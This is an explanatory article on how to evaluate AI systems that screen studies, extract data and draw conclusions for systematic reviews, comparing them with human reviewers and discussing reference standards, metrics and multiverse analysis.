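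The systems' rankings were much more stable than the judgements. Rankings based on different people's judgements had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order, so about 94% of pairs of systems kept their order.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a widely used test set from 2019. Eight researchers supplied two new sets of judgements for each topic. Overlap was only 15%, yet the correlation between rankings was 0.897. But some language models, and systems trained to imitate them, fell sharply in the ranking under the new judgements. The best systems, which scored 0.78 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, could also no longer be distinguished from human judges. Parry and colleagues suggest that a score above about 0.81 may mean a system has fitted itself to the original judges' opinions.

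Imperfect reference answers are therefore more useful for separating good systems from poor ones than for comparing the best systems with experts. Rankings can also be wrong when one system shares some of the reference's errors. In the example with 1,000 items, the AI was wrong on 5% of them and scored 89% against the original reference. A system that was wrong on only 2%, and shared none of the reference's errors, would score 88% and rank below it. Even from a correct ranking, a review team can't tell whether the best system is accurate enough to use.

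### The dispute over legal documents

Lawyers had a similar argument about machine review. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover, and many lawyers thought reading every document was the most reliable way to find them. Grossman and Cormack used TREC data from 2009 to compare full manual review with machine-assisted review, in which people read only a small share of the documents and software classifies or selects the rest. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The table shows averages over five requests. F1 combines recall and precision and stays close to the lower of the two.

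| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| Human reviewers | 59.3% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The differences in precision and F1 are far too large to be due to chance, but the difference in average recall is not statistically significant.

The reference standard began with the human reviewers' own decisions on a sample of documents. The competing teams could appeal any decision, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals. This procedure resembles discrepant analysis, but its bias differs because the human reviewers being tested also supplied the original answers. If the software made the same error as they did, both got credit for it. If the software was right but its team forgot to appeal, only the human reviewers got credit. The procedure did not favour the software, as long as the lawyer ruled accurately.

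Other features of the study may have favoured the machine-assisted teams. They could consult the senior lawyer beforehand about what counted as relevant, which may help explain why all five machine-assisted efforts beat Voorhees's limit of 65%, though the human reviewers had more detailed written guidance. Grossman and Cormack also chose two of the eleven teams because they expected them to make the best case for machine-assisted review, and Cormack had worked on one of the two. The comparison shows that machine-assisted review can beat ordinary human review, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

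Grossman and Cormack also describe an earlier study that shows how much the choice of reference matters. Two human teams each reviewed 5,000 documents from a merger investigation. The researchers first scored them against a reference that combined the teams' agreements with a senior lawyer's decisions on their disagreements, which gave F1 scores of 68.0% and 66.7%. Measured against the documents the company had originally handed over, the same reviews scored 28.1% and 27.2%, about 40 points lower, though the order of the teams stayed the same. Two machine-assisted teams scored 34.1% and 37.8% against the original documents. The researchers couldn't score them against the lawyer's decisions, because one of the two had used those decisions to build its classifications.

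Researchers then disputed why human reviewers are inconsistent. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the human reviewers had missed, and judged that 65% of the misses were plain errors, 31% were misreadings of the definition of relevance, and only 4% were open to argument. They returned to the question in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*. According to e-Discovery Team's *Analysis of the Official Report on the 2011 TREC Legal Track* (2012), a legal practitioner's commentary, Grossman and Cormack blamed human error, while Webber, Chandar and Carterette concluded that relevance is inherently fuzzy.

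The figure of 4% probably understates the role of opinion. Grossman and Cormack looked only at documents where the senior lawyer had already agreed with the software, and they classified the errors themselves. They also counted a document as open to argument only if its relevance was debatable under the lawyer's own interpretation. One request covered documents about the destruction or retention of records, and the lawyer counted as relevant automatic messages telling staff to delete emails because their mailboxes were nearly full. Leaving these out was an error under the lawyer's guidelines, but Grossman and Cormack accept that the request alone could reasonably be read either way.

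## How AI systems compare with human reviewers, task by task

Cao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* that AI could conduct and update systematic reviews with "superhuman performance". Their system, otto-SR, uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to convert each PDF to text, GPT-4.1 to screen abstracts and full texts, and o3-mini-high to extract the data, according to the developers' web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

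The revised abstract of the same paper uses "high performance" to describe language models instead of "superhuman", which still appears in Cao's conference abstract of May 2026. The results for screening and extraction are identical in all three versions, so the change in wording doesn't reflect new data on those tasks.

### The four phases of the otto-SR study

| Phase | Data | Reference standard | otto-SR | Human reviewers |
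|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | The original reviews' decisions after full-text screening | Sensitivity 96.7%, specificity 97.9% | Sensitivity 81.7%, specificity 98.1% |
| 2. Extraction | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in 7 reviews | The original reviews' data, after blinded adjudication | Accuracy 93.1% | Accuracy 79.7% |
| 3. Risk of bias | 345 studies from 12 reviews | The original reviews' ratings, after blinded adjudication | AC2 of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three tools | No comparison group |
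| 4. Whole reviews | 146,276 records for 12 Cochrane reviews | The original results, with human review of every discrepancy | 114 eligible studies | 64 eligible studies (original authors) |

The human reviewers in the first two phases were "graduate-level" researchers. In phase 1 they missed 18.3% of the studies that the original reviews had included, while otto-SR missed 3.3%. Specificity differed by only 0.2 percentage points, or about 65 records, so otto-SR did not find more of the included studies by keeping far more records.

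The "dual human" workflow in the first abstract had a miss rate of 18.3%, which looks high next to the 2.5% for pairs in the crowdsourcing trial, but that trial covered only abstracts. If the dual human reviewers also screened full texts, missing 10% of the eligible studies at each stage would have given them a total miss rate of 19%. They were also judged against another team's decisions, so excluding a study that team had included counted as a miss even if the exclusion was defensible.

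otto-SR faced the same test and still scored 96.7%. That is more than a perfect screener could have scored on five of the eight drug reviews that Ford and colleagues repeated. Either the reviews in phase 1 were cleaner, or otto-SR reproduced some of the original teams' mistakes, perhaps because GPT-4.1 had seen the published reviews in training.

In phase 2, the human researchers got 20.3% of the data points wrong, close to the rate for Tang and colleagues' postgraduate students after cross-checking and about twice the rate of provable errors in published reviews. The three studies defined errors differently, but the figures suggest that an experienced review team would have come closer to otto-SR's accuracy. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a similar system, also cautions that the otto-SR evaluation used a language model as a judge. Such a judge might be more lenient towards answers worded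 like a language model's.

In phase 3, the AC2 values were 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for the Newcastle-Ottawa scale for observational studies and 0.74 for QUADAS-2, which covers studies of diagnostic tests. The 0.98 cannot be compared with the kappa of 0.16 among four experienced RoB 2 raters, because AC2 gives partial credit and tends to be high when most ratings fall in one category. Even if the agreement is as close as it looks, it shows only that otto-SR follows the conventions behind one set of ratings. Armijo-Olivo and colleagues' panel and the Cochrane authors had each settled on a set of ratings too, and the two sets hardly agreed.

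In Phase 4, otto-SR found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64, and it wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. Cao and colleagues were updating the reviews as well as reproducing them, so some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches. According to the first abstract, the original authors "likely missed" a median of 2 studies per review. An extra 50 studies would average about four per review, so a few reviews probably account for most of them.

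People checked much of the work that the first abstract says language models can do "autonomously". Two reviewers examined every discrepancy, and the final meta-analyses used human-verified screening and extraction results. Phase 4 therefore measures otto-SR and its human checkers together. Checking discrepancies also can't catch errors that otto-SR shared with the original authors. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* reports that the developers had not released the tool publicly as of 2026, so other teams can't easily test it on their own reviews.

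### AI-assisted extraction in six live reviews

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared data extraction with and without AI in six ongoing reviews, on topics from hospital infections to bereavement care. One group extracted the data without AI. In the other group, Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them. The study used three successive versions, Claude 2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet. Adjudicators compared the results for 9,341 data items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced which answer.

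The AI-assisted method was correct on 91.0% of items and the human-only method on 89.0%. The next table breaks down the errors, using figures from the paper and from Gartlehner's (2025) slides about the study, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| Share of all items | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
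| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| All errors | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Most errors in both methods were omissions. The AI-assisted method produced slightly more fabricated data, about 75 items against 47, even though a person had verified Claude's output. The paper reports a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the AI-assisted method, but this can't be the share of entered values that were correct, because misplaced and miscalculated data alone made up 2.5% of all items.

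The two-point advantage is less certain than the paper's confidence intervals imply. The interval for the AI-assisted method, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about as wide as it would be if all 9,341 items were unrelated. But 3,265 of the items came from seven studies of behavioural counselling, and an extractor who misunderstands one study may get dozens of its items wrong. For major errors, the two methods' intervals overlap even as published.

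The time saving was larger. With AI assistance, the median time per study fell from 125 minutes to 84, although in the nerve block review the AI-assisted method took longer, at 85 minutes compared with 60.

### How two accurate methods can disagree on a fifth of the items

Each method was right about 90% of the time, but the two gave the same answer on only 77.2% of items. Methods with similar error rates can disagree because they make their errors on different items.

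If they never err on the same item, a 9.0% error rate and an 11.0% error rate produce disagreement on 20.0% of items. The observed figure was 22.8%. On at least 2.8% of items, or about 260, the answers must therefore have differed without the adjudicators counting either as wrong. Gartlehner's slides include a category of "inconsequential" differences, which might cover these items. The simplest breakdown that fits all the published figures is this:

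| Outcome | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 77.2% |
| Different answers, only the AI-assisted one wrong | 9.0% |
| Different answers, only the human-only one wrong | 11.0% |
| Different answers, neither counted as wrong | 2.8% |

The first, third and fourth rows add up to the AI-assisted method's accuracy of 91.0%. Treating the human extraction as correct would have put the method's accuracy at 77.2%.

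The breakdown leaves out errors that both methods made identically. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a preprint, used "enhanced human data extraction" as the reference standard. Where the two methods differed, adjudicators consulted the articles and corrected the human answer if it was wrong. Suppose both methods gave the same wrong answer on another 3% of items. Their true accuracies would be 88.0% and 86.0%, but the gap would still be two points. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the two methods are about equally accurate than that either is right 90% of the time.

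### Extraction without a human check

Gartlehner and colleagues tested Claude with a person verifying its work, so their results don't show how accurate it is alone. An earlier pilot described in the slides tested Claude alone on 16 items from each of ten trials. Claude made six errors in 160 items, an accuracy of 96.3%. It missed four items, rounded one number wrongly and invented the data for one treatment group. The live reviews averaged 148 items per study, many of them presumably harder to find.

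Accuracy depends heavily on which items a test includes. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* compared three models on 36 studies. Claude 3 Sonnet extracted 92.4% of background entries without error, Gemini 1.5 Pro 90.2% and ChatGPT-4o 81.6%. For outcome entries, ChatGPT-4o's figure was 64.4%. The test had 504 background entries and 208 outcome entries, so ChatGPT-4o's overall score would be about 77%, well above its accuracy on the outcome data that go into a meta-analysis. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own answers changed the background scores only modestly.

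*What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini extracted data from trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. The extracted data were usually right, and the main problem was again that the models left out key information. A person who checks only the extracted entries will catch a wrong number more easily than a missing one.

Scores can also drop when a method is tested on data from outside the project that developed it. The average accuracy of one extraction method based on GPT-4o fell to 84.4% on an external dataset. Its developers used that dataset to adjust the method and reached 96.3%, but only another new dataset could show whether the improvement would carry over to other data.

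### Screening with other models

Screening results vary just as much with the test. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on records from 23 Cochrane reviews. On a balanced set of 800 records, the highest sensitivity was 100% for a model and 77.5% for a human researcher. The highest precision was similar, at 93% for a model and 91% for a human. The best combinations of model and instructions then screened 119,695 records from realistic searches. Their sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%, but their precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4%, reviewers would have to read 250 full texts for every eligible study they found.

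Most of this fall is arithmetic, because precision drops as eligible records become rarer. The screener in the walking example had a precision of 28%, but this would be 95% if half the records were eligible and 2% if one in 1,000 were. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to the workload in a real review.

Measured sensitivity also depends on whether the AI is compared with reviewers' abstract-stage decisions or their final ones. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a review of drugs for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, and on two later updates. GPT-4o kept every study that the reviewers finally included. Its sensitivity was between 58% and 100% when measured against the records that people had kept at the abstract stage, but people later excluded all the records it missed. The comparison with final decisions is the one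 that matters for the review's completeness.

Models also differ from one another. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each found at least 90% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage in all five reviews, while Qwen 2.5 found between 77% and 89%. Qwen 2.5 also reduced workload the most, which is easier for a model that rejects more papers. The smallest review had only 20 eligible studies, so finding one more or one fewer would change a model's score on that review by about five percentage points.

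Figalová and colleagues tested more recent models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1, on the 1,131 records from their review about gaze. Unlike most drug reviews, theirs required screeners to interpret a concept, because a study could track people's eyes without examining what a gaze means to others. The table compares the models with the review's lead author and with four trained students who split the records.

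| Screener | Records kept | Eligible records found |
|---|---|---|
| Lead author, student team and two runs of GPT-5.4, in batches of about 100 | 42% to 45% | 82% to 83% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 67% |
| Gemini 3, in batches of about 100 | 63% | 77% |
| Gemini 3, all records at once | 59% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1, in batches of about 100 | 57% | 84% |

When the team submitted the records in batches, GPT-5.4 did about as well as people. It agreed with the lead author on 71% of records and with the students on 74%, while the lead author and the students agreed with each other on 73%. When the team submitted all the records in one file, GPT-5.4's sensitivity was about 16 points lower, a larger difference than that between most of the models. It would therefore be hard to apply a result for GPT-5.4 elsewhere without knowing how the team submitted the records.

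The reference standard slightly favours some of these screeners. The lead author alone judged the full texts, so she may have repeated some of her earlier judgements. The team chose which full texts to read using only the decisions of the lead author, the students, the first GPT-5.4 run and the Gemini 3 batches, so an eligible record that only Gemini 3.1 kept could not count in its favour.

### Scores that hide missed studies

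Few screening papers report the figures that a review team needs. Madeyski and colleagues found that 17 of the 29 papers they examined reported accuracy. In one benchmark they reanalysed, the model gemma:7b rejected every record, including all 172 relevant studies, and still had an accuracy of 96.2%.

They recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect screening and about 0 for guessing. It uses all four counts: relevant records kept (TP) and rejected (FN), and irrelevant records kept (FP) and rejected (TN).

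MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

This formula gives a missed study the same weight as an unnecessary full-text check, so Madeyski and colleagues add a weighted version that counts each relevant record ten times. The next table shows three models from the same benchmark.

| Model | Relevant studies found | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
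|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma:7b | 0 of 172 | 0 | 96.2% | Undefined | Undefined |
| llama3-Athene:70b | 47 of 172 | 82 | 95.4% | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| llama3.1:8b | 82 of 172 | 281 | 91.8% | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Accuracy ranks the three in reverse order of usefulness to a reviewer who wants to find studies. MCC doesn't distinguish between the last two, while weighted MCC ranks the one that found more studies higher. In a larger dataset of 9,695 software-engineering articles, the model with the best accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant studies, the one with the best MCC missed 43.9%, and the one with the best weighted MCC missed 5.8%.

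The weight of ten is a judgement, and Madeyski and colleagues advise teams to set it for their own review. A single score can also hide an unacceptable result. The best of these three models still missed more than half of the relevant studies, so a team should look at the number missed before any summary score. Five of the 29 papers claimed that a model saved work, but none of them accounted for the consequences of missing studies.

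### Running the same model twice

A model can give different answers to the same question and instructions. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice in the same way. The two runs found almost the same number of eligible records, but their decisions differed on 94 of the 1,131 records, 29 of which were eligible. A team that ran the model once would have lost some of these 29 by chance. Keeping every record that either run kept would have raised sensitivity from about 83% to 87%, but would have required reading more full texts.

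Two runs that agree on 91.7% of records are still more consistent than the lead author and the students were. Consistent runs can still be inaccurate, however, because a model that always misreads the same criterion will make the same mistakes each time.

*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) ran a Gemini-based screening workflow 30 times, and every pair of runs agreed on at least 91% of records. This doesn't show that over 90% of records got the same decision in every run, as the paper infers. If the workflow decided 18% of the records by coin flip, any two runs would disagree on only about 9% of records, yet nearly all of that 18% would change at least once in 30 runs. The useful figure for a review team is how many eligible records get different decisions in different runs.

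Two people also screened the records in this test once, with a sensitivity of 85%. Human screeners had similar sensitivities in the otto-SR study (82%) and in Figalová and colleagues' study (82% to 83%). These results suggest that people often appear to miss 15% to 18% of eligible studies when scored against someone else's reference standard. Some of these will be real misses and others differences of interpretation, and an AI system that scores higher may be better at avoiding either.

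### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced the models used in otto-SR and in the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, so those results are weak evidence of how accurate current models are. More recent tests have used harder material and often lack a human comparison group. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) presents AgentSLR, an automated workflow for reviews of infectious diseases. According to the summary of its results in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), five leading models did worst at extracting structured data, and none was reliable enough to work unsupervised.

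In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026) used the same collection of expert reviews to test their own system with gpt-6-luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Screening covered 5,614 records on Lassa, Nipah, SARS and Zika, 854 of which experts had included. The best F1 score, averaged over the decisions to include and exclude, was 0.776. Extraction covered five items, such as the transmission routes in a disease model, across 178 papers, and the best F1 was 0.788.

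These scores are lower than otto-SR's 93.1%, but they don't show that newer models are worse. F1 and accuracy are different measures, and a paper may contain several disease models, each with its own list of routes and interventions to capture. The scores may also overstate ReviewPilot's performance, because Xue and colleagues refined its instructions using results on the same records. They ran each model once, so some of the differences between systems could be due to chance. The experts' answers served as the reference, so the test can't show how well a second group of experts would have done.

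*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* describes a planned study that will directly compare a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with human reviewers on 100 trials in children. A person will again verify the model's output. The researchers will repeat some of the extractions after a week and after a month to see whether the answers change, and will test whether Claude can find its own errors. A blinded adjudicator will consult the trial reports only where the two methods differ, so this study too will miss any error that both make.

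## Judging the conclusion of a whole review

Readers act on a review's conclusion, and an AI system can score well on every step and still get the conclusion wrong. *meta-pipe* illustrates this with ten stages that are each 95% accurate. If their errors are unrelated, all ten stages are correct only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A meta-analysis of ten trials needs 40 numbers if each trial supplies the number of events and participants in two groups. At otto-SR's extraction accuracy of 93.1%, all 40 would be correct about 6% of the time, again assuming unrelated errors.

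These calculations overstate the danger because most errors don't change the conclusion, as Xu and colleagues found when they corrected published meta-analyses. An error's effect depends largely on which trial it involves. In the walking example, leaving out Trial C hardly changed the pooled estimate. Missing Trial B instead would give the screener the same sensitivity but move the estimate from −6.0 to −10.0.

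Other errors arise between steps, so scores for individual steps don't measure them. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) describe in *PARIS* a system in which 15 AI agents pass files to one another. They audited two complete runs and found counts that had drifted from one agent to the next.

### Keeping each number in its place

A system can copy a number correctly from a trial but use it for the wrong outcome. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how several systems handled a review of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot, for large strokes. The review needed deaths within 90 days. In one trial, these were 68 of 177 patients with thrombectomy and 71 of 171 without it. OpenHands, a general-purpose agent, instead entered the deaths in hospital, which were 42 of 178 and 44 of 174.

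Both pairs of numbers give a relative risk of 0.93. The mistake roughly halves the trial's weight and makes the death rate after thrombectomy look like 24% instead of 38%, but it would hardly move the pooled relative risk. A count of wrong entries would treat this mistake the same as one that changes a trial's relative risk. In another trial from the same review, for example, meta-pipe entered 58 poor outcomes in the thrombectomy group where the reference answer was 36, which makes that trial's relative risk 1.6 times as high.

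MetaRigor is designed to prevent such mix-ups. It labels every result with its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and type of analysis, and keeps the labels attached until the final manuscript. A language model decides whether a reported result matches the one specified in the protocol. Ordinary programs do the arithmetic and check that each number links to a passage in the source.

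Xie, Li and colleagues tested MetaRigor on seven reviews, starting from data extraction, so they did not test searching or screening. Its final output contained 1,539 of 2,133 reference facts (72.2%), and 82.6% of the facts it reported were correct. Its F1 score was 77.0%, compared with 67.2% for the best competitor, the general-purpose agent Codex CLI. F1 is calculated from individual facts, so it doesn't measure how many of the seven reviews' conclusions were sound.

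### Tests against a published conclusion

Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) scored AI systems' conclusions in *MetaSyn*. They collected 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals and tested systems on 86 of them. Each system received the research question, searched 140,585 article records for evidence, and wrote a report. Annotators had labelled each published conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and the system's conclusion had to match that label.

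The best search method's top 200 results contained 91.7% of the articles that the original reviewers had included. But a selection of the results shows that much of this evidence did not appear in the reports.

| System | Included articles listed in the report | Screening accuracy | Direction matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, best search | 51.2% | 94.8% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, keyword search | 45.4% | 96.2% | 59.3% |
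| GLM-5.1, general semantic search | 48.5% | 95.8% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4, best search | 48.4% | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a separate screening step | 39.3% | 86.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4 in Open Deep Research, an agent | 27.2% | 80.5% | 51.2% |

The first and last systems matched the direction equally often, although one listed almost twice as many of the included articles. Moving from keyword search to the best method raised the share of included articles listed by all three models that Xie, Su and colleagues tested this way, but two of the three then matched the direction less often. With only 86 questions, each percentage could be off by about 10 points by chance, so the table isn't enough to rank the systems on direction. It does show that a system can screen with 95% accuracy and still reach a conclusion that differs from the published one nearly half the time.

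Even when GPT-5.4 received only the articles that the reviewers had included, its reports listed just 48.0% of them, so searching was not the main obstacle. Because it wrote each report in a single pass from titles and abstracts, this figure may partly reflect how many studies a model tends to cite in a report rather than how many it would judge eligible one by one.

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested 24 models without requiring them to search for or screen studies. They turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions and gave the models the studies behind each finding. Each question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The most accurate model, DeepSeek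 V3, matched Cochrane on 62.4% of questions (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%). Models did worst where Cochrane's reviewers had called the effect uncertain, and Polzak and colleagues conclude that, unlike human experts, models aren't sceptical enough of weak evidence.

The data are not enough to support that comparison with experts, because no second team of experts answered the questions, and human reviewers also disagree about when evidence is too weak to support a conclusion. For about two-thirds of the 329 articles, the models saw only the abstract. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.5% when all the studies agreed with the review and 41.2% when none did, but this gap doesn't necessarily show that it failed to question the studies. DeepSeek V3 had itself decided which studies agreed, by answering the question from one study at a time, so a question it found easy was likely to be classed as one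 where the studies agreed. Developers have since replaced these models, so the 62.4% figure is weak evidence about current ones.

Tests of numerical agreement have to specify how close two estimates must be to count as agreeing. In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) used their automated system to review whether messages written by language models persuade people more than other messages do. The system included eight studies, five of which were among the seven in a human meta-analysis of the same question. Its pooled estimate was 0.143 standard deviations in favour of language models (0.059 to 0.226), while the human estimate was 0.020.

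Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two conclusions broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance that earlier researchers had used for reanalyses. That tolerance is ten times the human estimate, so any result from −0.18 to 0.22 would have counted as similar, including results that support the opposite conclusion. Some of the gap does not reflect a mistake, since one extra study appeared after the human team's search. But another measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them, and Taherinezhad and colleagues accept that including it was an error.

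Checking only the direction is even more lenient, because 0.143 and 0.020 are both positive. According to Cruz and colleagues, another automated system, LUMEN, was reported to agree in direction with published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes.

### What one match proves

Suppose five human teams and an AI system have independently reviewed whether a drug reduces hospital admissions. All the figures are invented, and a relative risk below 1 favours the drug.

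| Review | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.95 | Yes |
| Human B | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.99 | Yes |
| Human C | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.05 | No |
| Human D | 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.07 | No |
| Human E | 0.97 | 0.85 to 1.11 | No |
| AI | 0.90 | 0.80 to 1.01 | No |

The AI's conclusion would count as wrong in a benchmark built on review A but right in one built on review D. Across the five reviews, the AI scores 60% on average. The human reviews average only 40% by the same measure, because just four of the ten possible pairs (A with B, and the three pairs among C, D and E) agree on significance.

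When human reviews of a question disagree, a match with one of them shows that some competent team reached the same conclusion as the AI. A mismatch shows even less, though it is much better evidence of a mistake when all the human reviews agree. A benchmark score such as 62.4% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how a second human team would have scored on the same questions.

### Placing the AI among several human reviews

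One remedy is to check whether the AI's review differs from human reviews more than the human reviews differ from one another. The organizers need several teams to answer the same question, with the same search date, without seeing each other's work, as the York and Oregon teams did for rhBMP-2. The organizers then convert all the estimates to one scale, which for relative risks is usually the logarithm because it treats a halving and a doubling as equally large. Finally, they compare the average distance between two human reviews with the average distance between the AI's review and a human review.

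In the example, two human reviews differ by about 9% on average, and the AI differs from a human review by about 6%, so it passes. Its estimate is also very close to the average of the five, which is 0.90 on the logarithmic scale.

It is tempting to use a simpler rule and require the AI to fall between the lowest and highest human estimates, 0.82 and 0.97. That rule is too strict for so few reviews. If a sixth human team were just like the other five, its estimate would be the lowest or the highest of the six one time in three, and the team would fail. A range that should contain 95% of such estimates is much wider:

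average ± 2.78 × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/5)

Here 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five reviews can estimate the spread only roughly. On the logarithmic scale, the average is −0.107 and the standard deviation is 0.068, so the range runs from −0.313 to 0.099, which converts back to a relative risk of 0.73 to 1.10. An AI could report that the drug prevents a quarter of admissions, or that it causes 8% more, and still pass. Twenty reviews as consistent as those of implantable defibrillators would make the test much stricter, but few questions have that many reviews.

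Answers near the average are also more likely to pass this test. A model that had seen all five reviews in training could easily pass by averaging their results, without reading any trials. Because the reviews share many trials, five similar answers are much weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be.

### Running every defensible analysis

A multiverse analysis, also called a study of "vibration of effects", is another approach, and it doesn't need other reviews. Researchers run the meta-analysis in every way that a competent team might have chosen. Before seeing any results, they list the decisions open to judgement and the acceptable options for each. They remove combinations that nobody would defend or that would change the question. A program runs the rest, and the researchers report the range of estimates, how many are significant and which decisions affect the results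 most.

One such study compared nalmefene and naltrexone, two drugs for alcohol problems. A meta-analysis funded by nalmefene's manufacturer had favoured nalmefene, while another had found no significant difference. No trial had compared the two directly, so the researchers used 60 trials that compared one or the other with placebo. They ran 9,216 meta-analyses, varying choices such as the type of patient, the outcome, the length of treatment and whether to include unpublished trials.

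The median result favoured nalmefene by only 0.04 standard deviations. But 425 of the analyses found nalmefene significantly better, and 616 found naltrexone significantly better. The central 98% of estimates ranged from 0.29 standard deviations in favour of one drug to 0.29 in favour of the other. An AI system that reproduced either published conclusion would have matched a real review, but the match would not have shown how much the result depended on the choice of analysis.

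Other conclusions hold under almost any reasonable choice. In *Vibration of effects resulting from treatment selection in mixed-treatment comparisons*, Vinatier, Palpacuer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 522 trials of 21 antidepressants using network meta-analysis, which compares many treatments at once, partly through indirect comparisons. They ran more than four million analyses, varying only which treatments they included. Of the 231 possible pairs of treatments, including placebo, 172 (74%) had estimates in opposite directions at the 1st and 99th percentiles, and 57 (25%) had significant results in both directions. None of the comparisons between an antidepressant and placebo reversed in this way. An AI review that ranked two similar antidepressants would therefore deserve much less trust than one that concluded both drugs work better than placebo, even if each review matched a published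 one.

Ordinary meta-analyses are often more stable than indirect comparisons. Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of bias due to selective inclusion of study effect estimates*, examined 39 meta-analyses on diet and health. They varied only which of a study's eligible results went into the calculation, which gave a median of 288 possible pooled estimates per meta-analysis. The median gap between the largest and smallest estimates was just 0.09 standard deviations, though in one case it was 1.37. Kanukula and colleagues did not vary which studies were included, so the full range of defensible results would be wider.

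For the invented drug, suppose the team accepts three lengths of follow-up, two definitions of admission, and two options each for trials at high risk of bias, unpublished trials and the statistical model, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 analyses. Their relative risks run from 0.80 to 1.02, with a median of 0.91, and 14 of the 48 are statistically significant. The AI's 0.90 is typical. "The drug may slightly reduce admissions" would be a fair conclusion, but "the drug reduces admissions" would depend on choices that other competent teams wouldn't make. An AI can therefore fail the test because of its wording even when its estimate is reasonable.

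The 14 significant results don't mean that the drug has a 29% chance of working, because all 48 analyses reuse the same trials, and adding another length of follow-up would change the percentage without adding any evidence. Choosing which options to list is also a judgement. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, a multiverse analysis of a field with more than 80 earlier meta-analyses, examines, among other things, whether results depend on correcting for publication bias or on using only the best trials. A team that left either decision off its list would get a narrower range of results and might trust it too much.

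### Waiting for a large trial

An AI's answer can also be compared with the result of a large trial that reports later. This brings in new evidence, whereas the previous tests compare the answer with other ways of reading the same studies. LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues applied this test to human-conducted meta-analyses in *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (1997). According to *The Promise and Problems of Meta-Analysis*, a journal editorial reposted in 2006, they searched four leading medical journals for trials with at least 1,000 participants, then looked for earlier meta-analyses on similar topics. They found 12 trials and 19 meta-analyses that shared 40 outcomes. Agreement was somewhat better than chance, with kappas in the range usually called slight to fair.

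Large trials also disagree with each other, so that result is less damaging to meta-analysis than it looks. *Discrepancies among megatrials* (Furukawa, Streiner and Hori, 2000) compared 289 pairs of trials, each with more than 1,000 participants, that had tested the same treatment for the same outcome in the same kind of patient. The results were statistically compatible in 73% of pairs, compared with the roughly 95% expected if every pair had measured an identical effect. The kappa for their statistical conclusions was 0.40, and 0.33 among the trials from LeLorier and colleagues' paper. Furukawa and colleagues conclude that large trials agree with each other about as well as meta-analyses agree with them. One later trial is therefore a weak basis for passing or failing a review.

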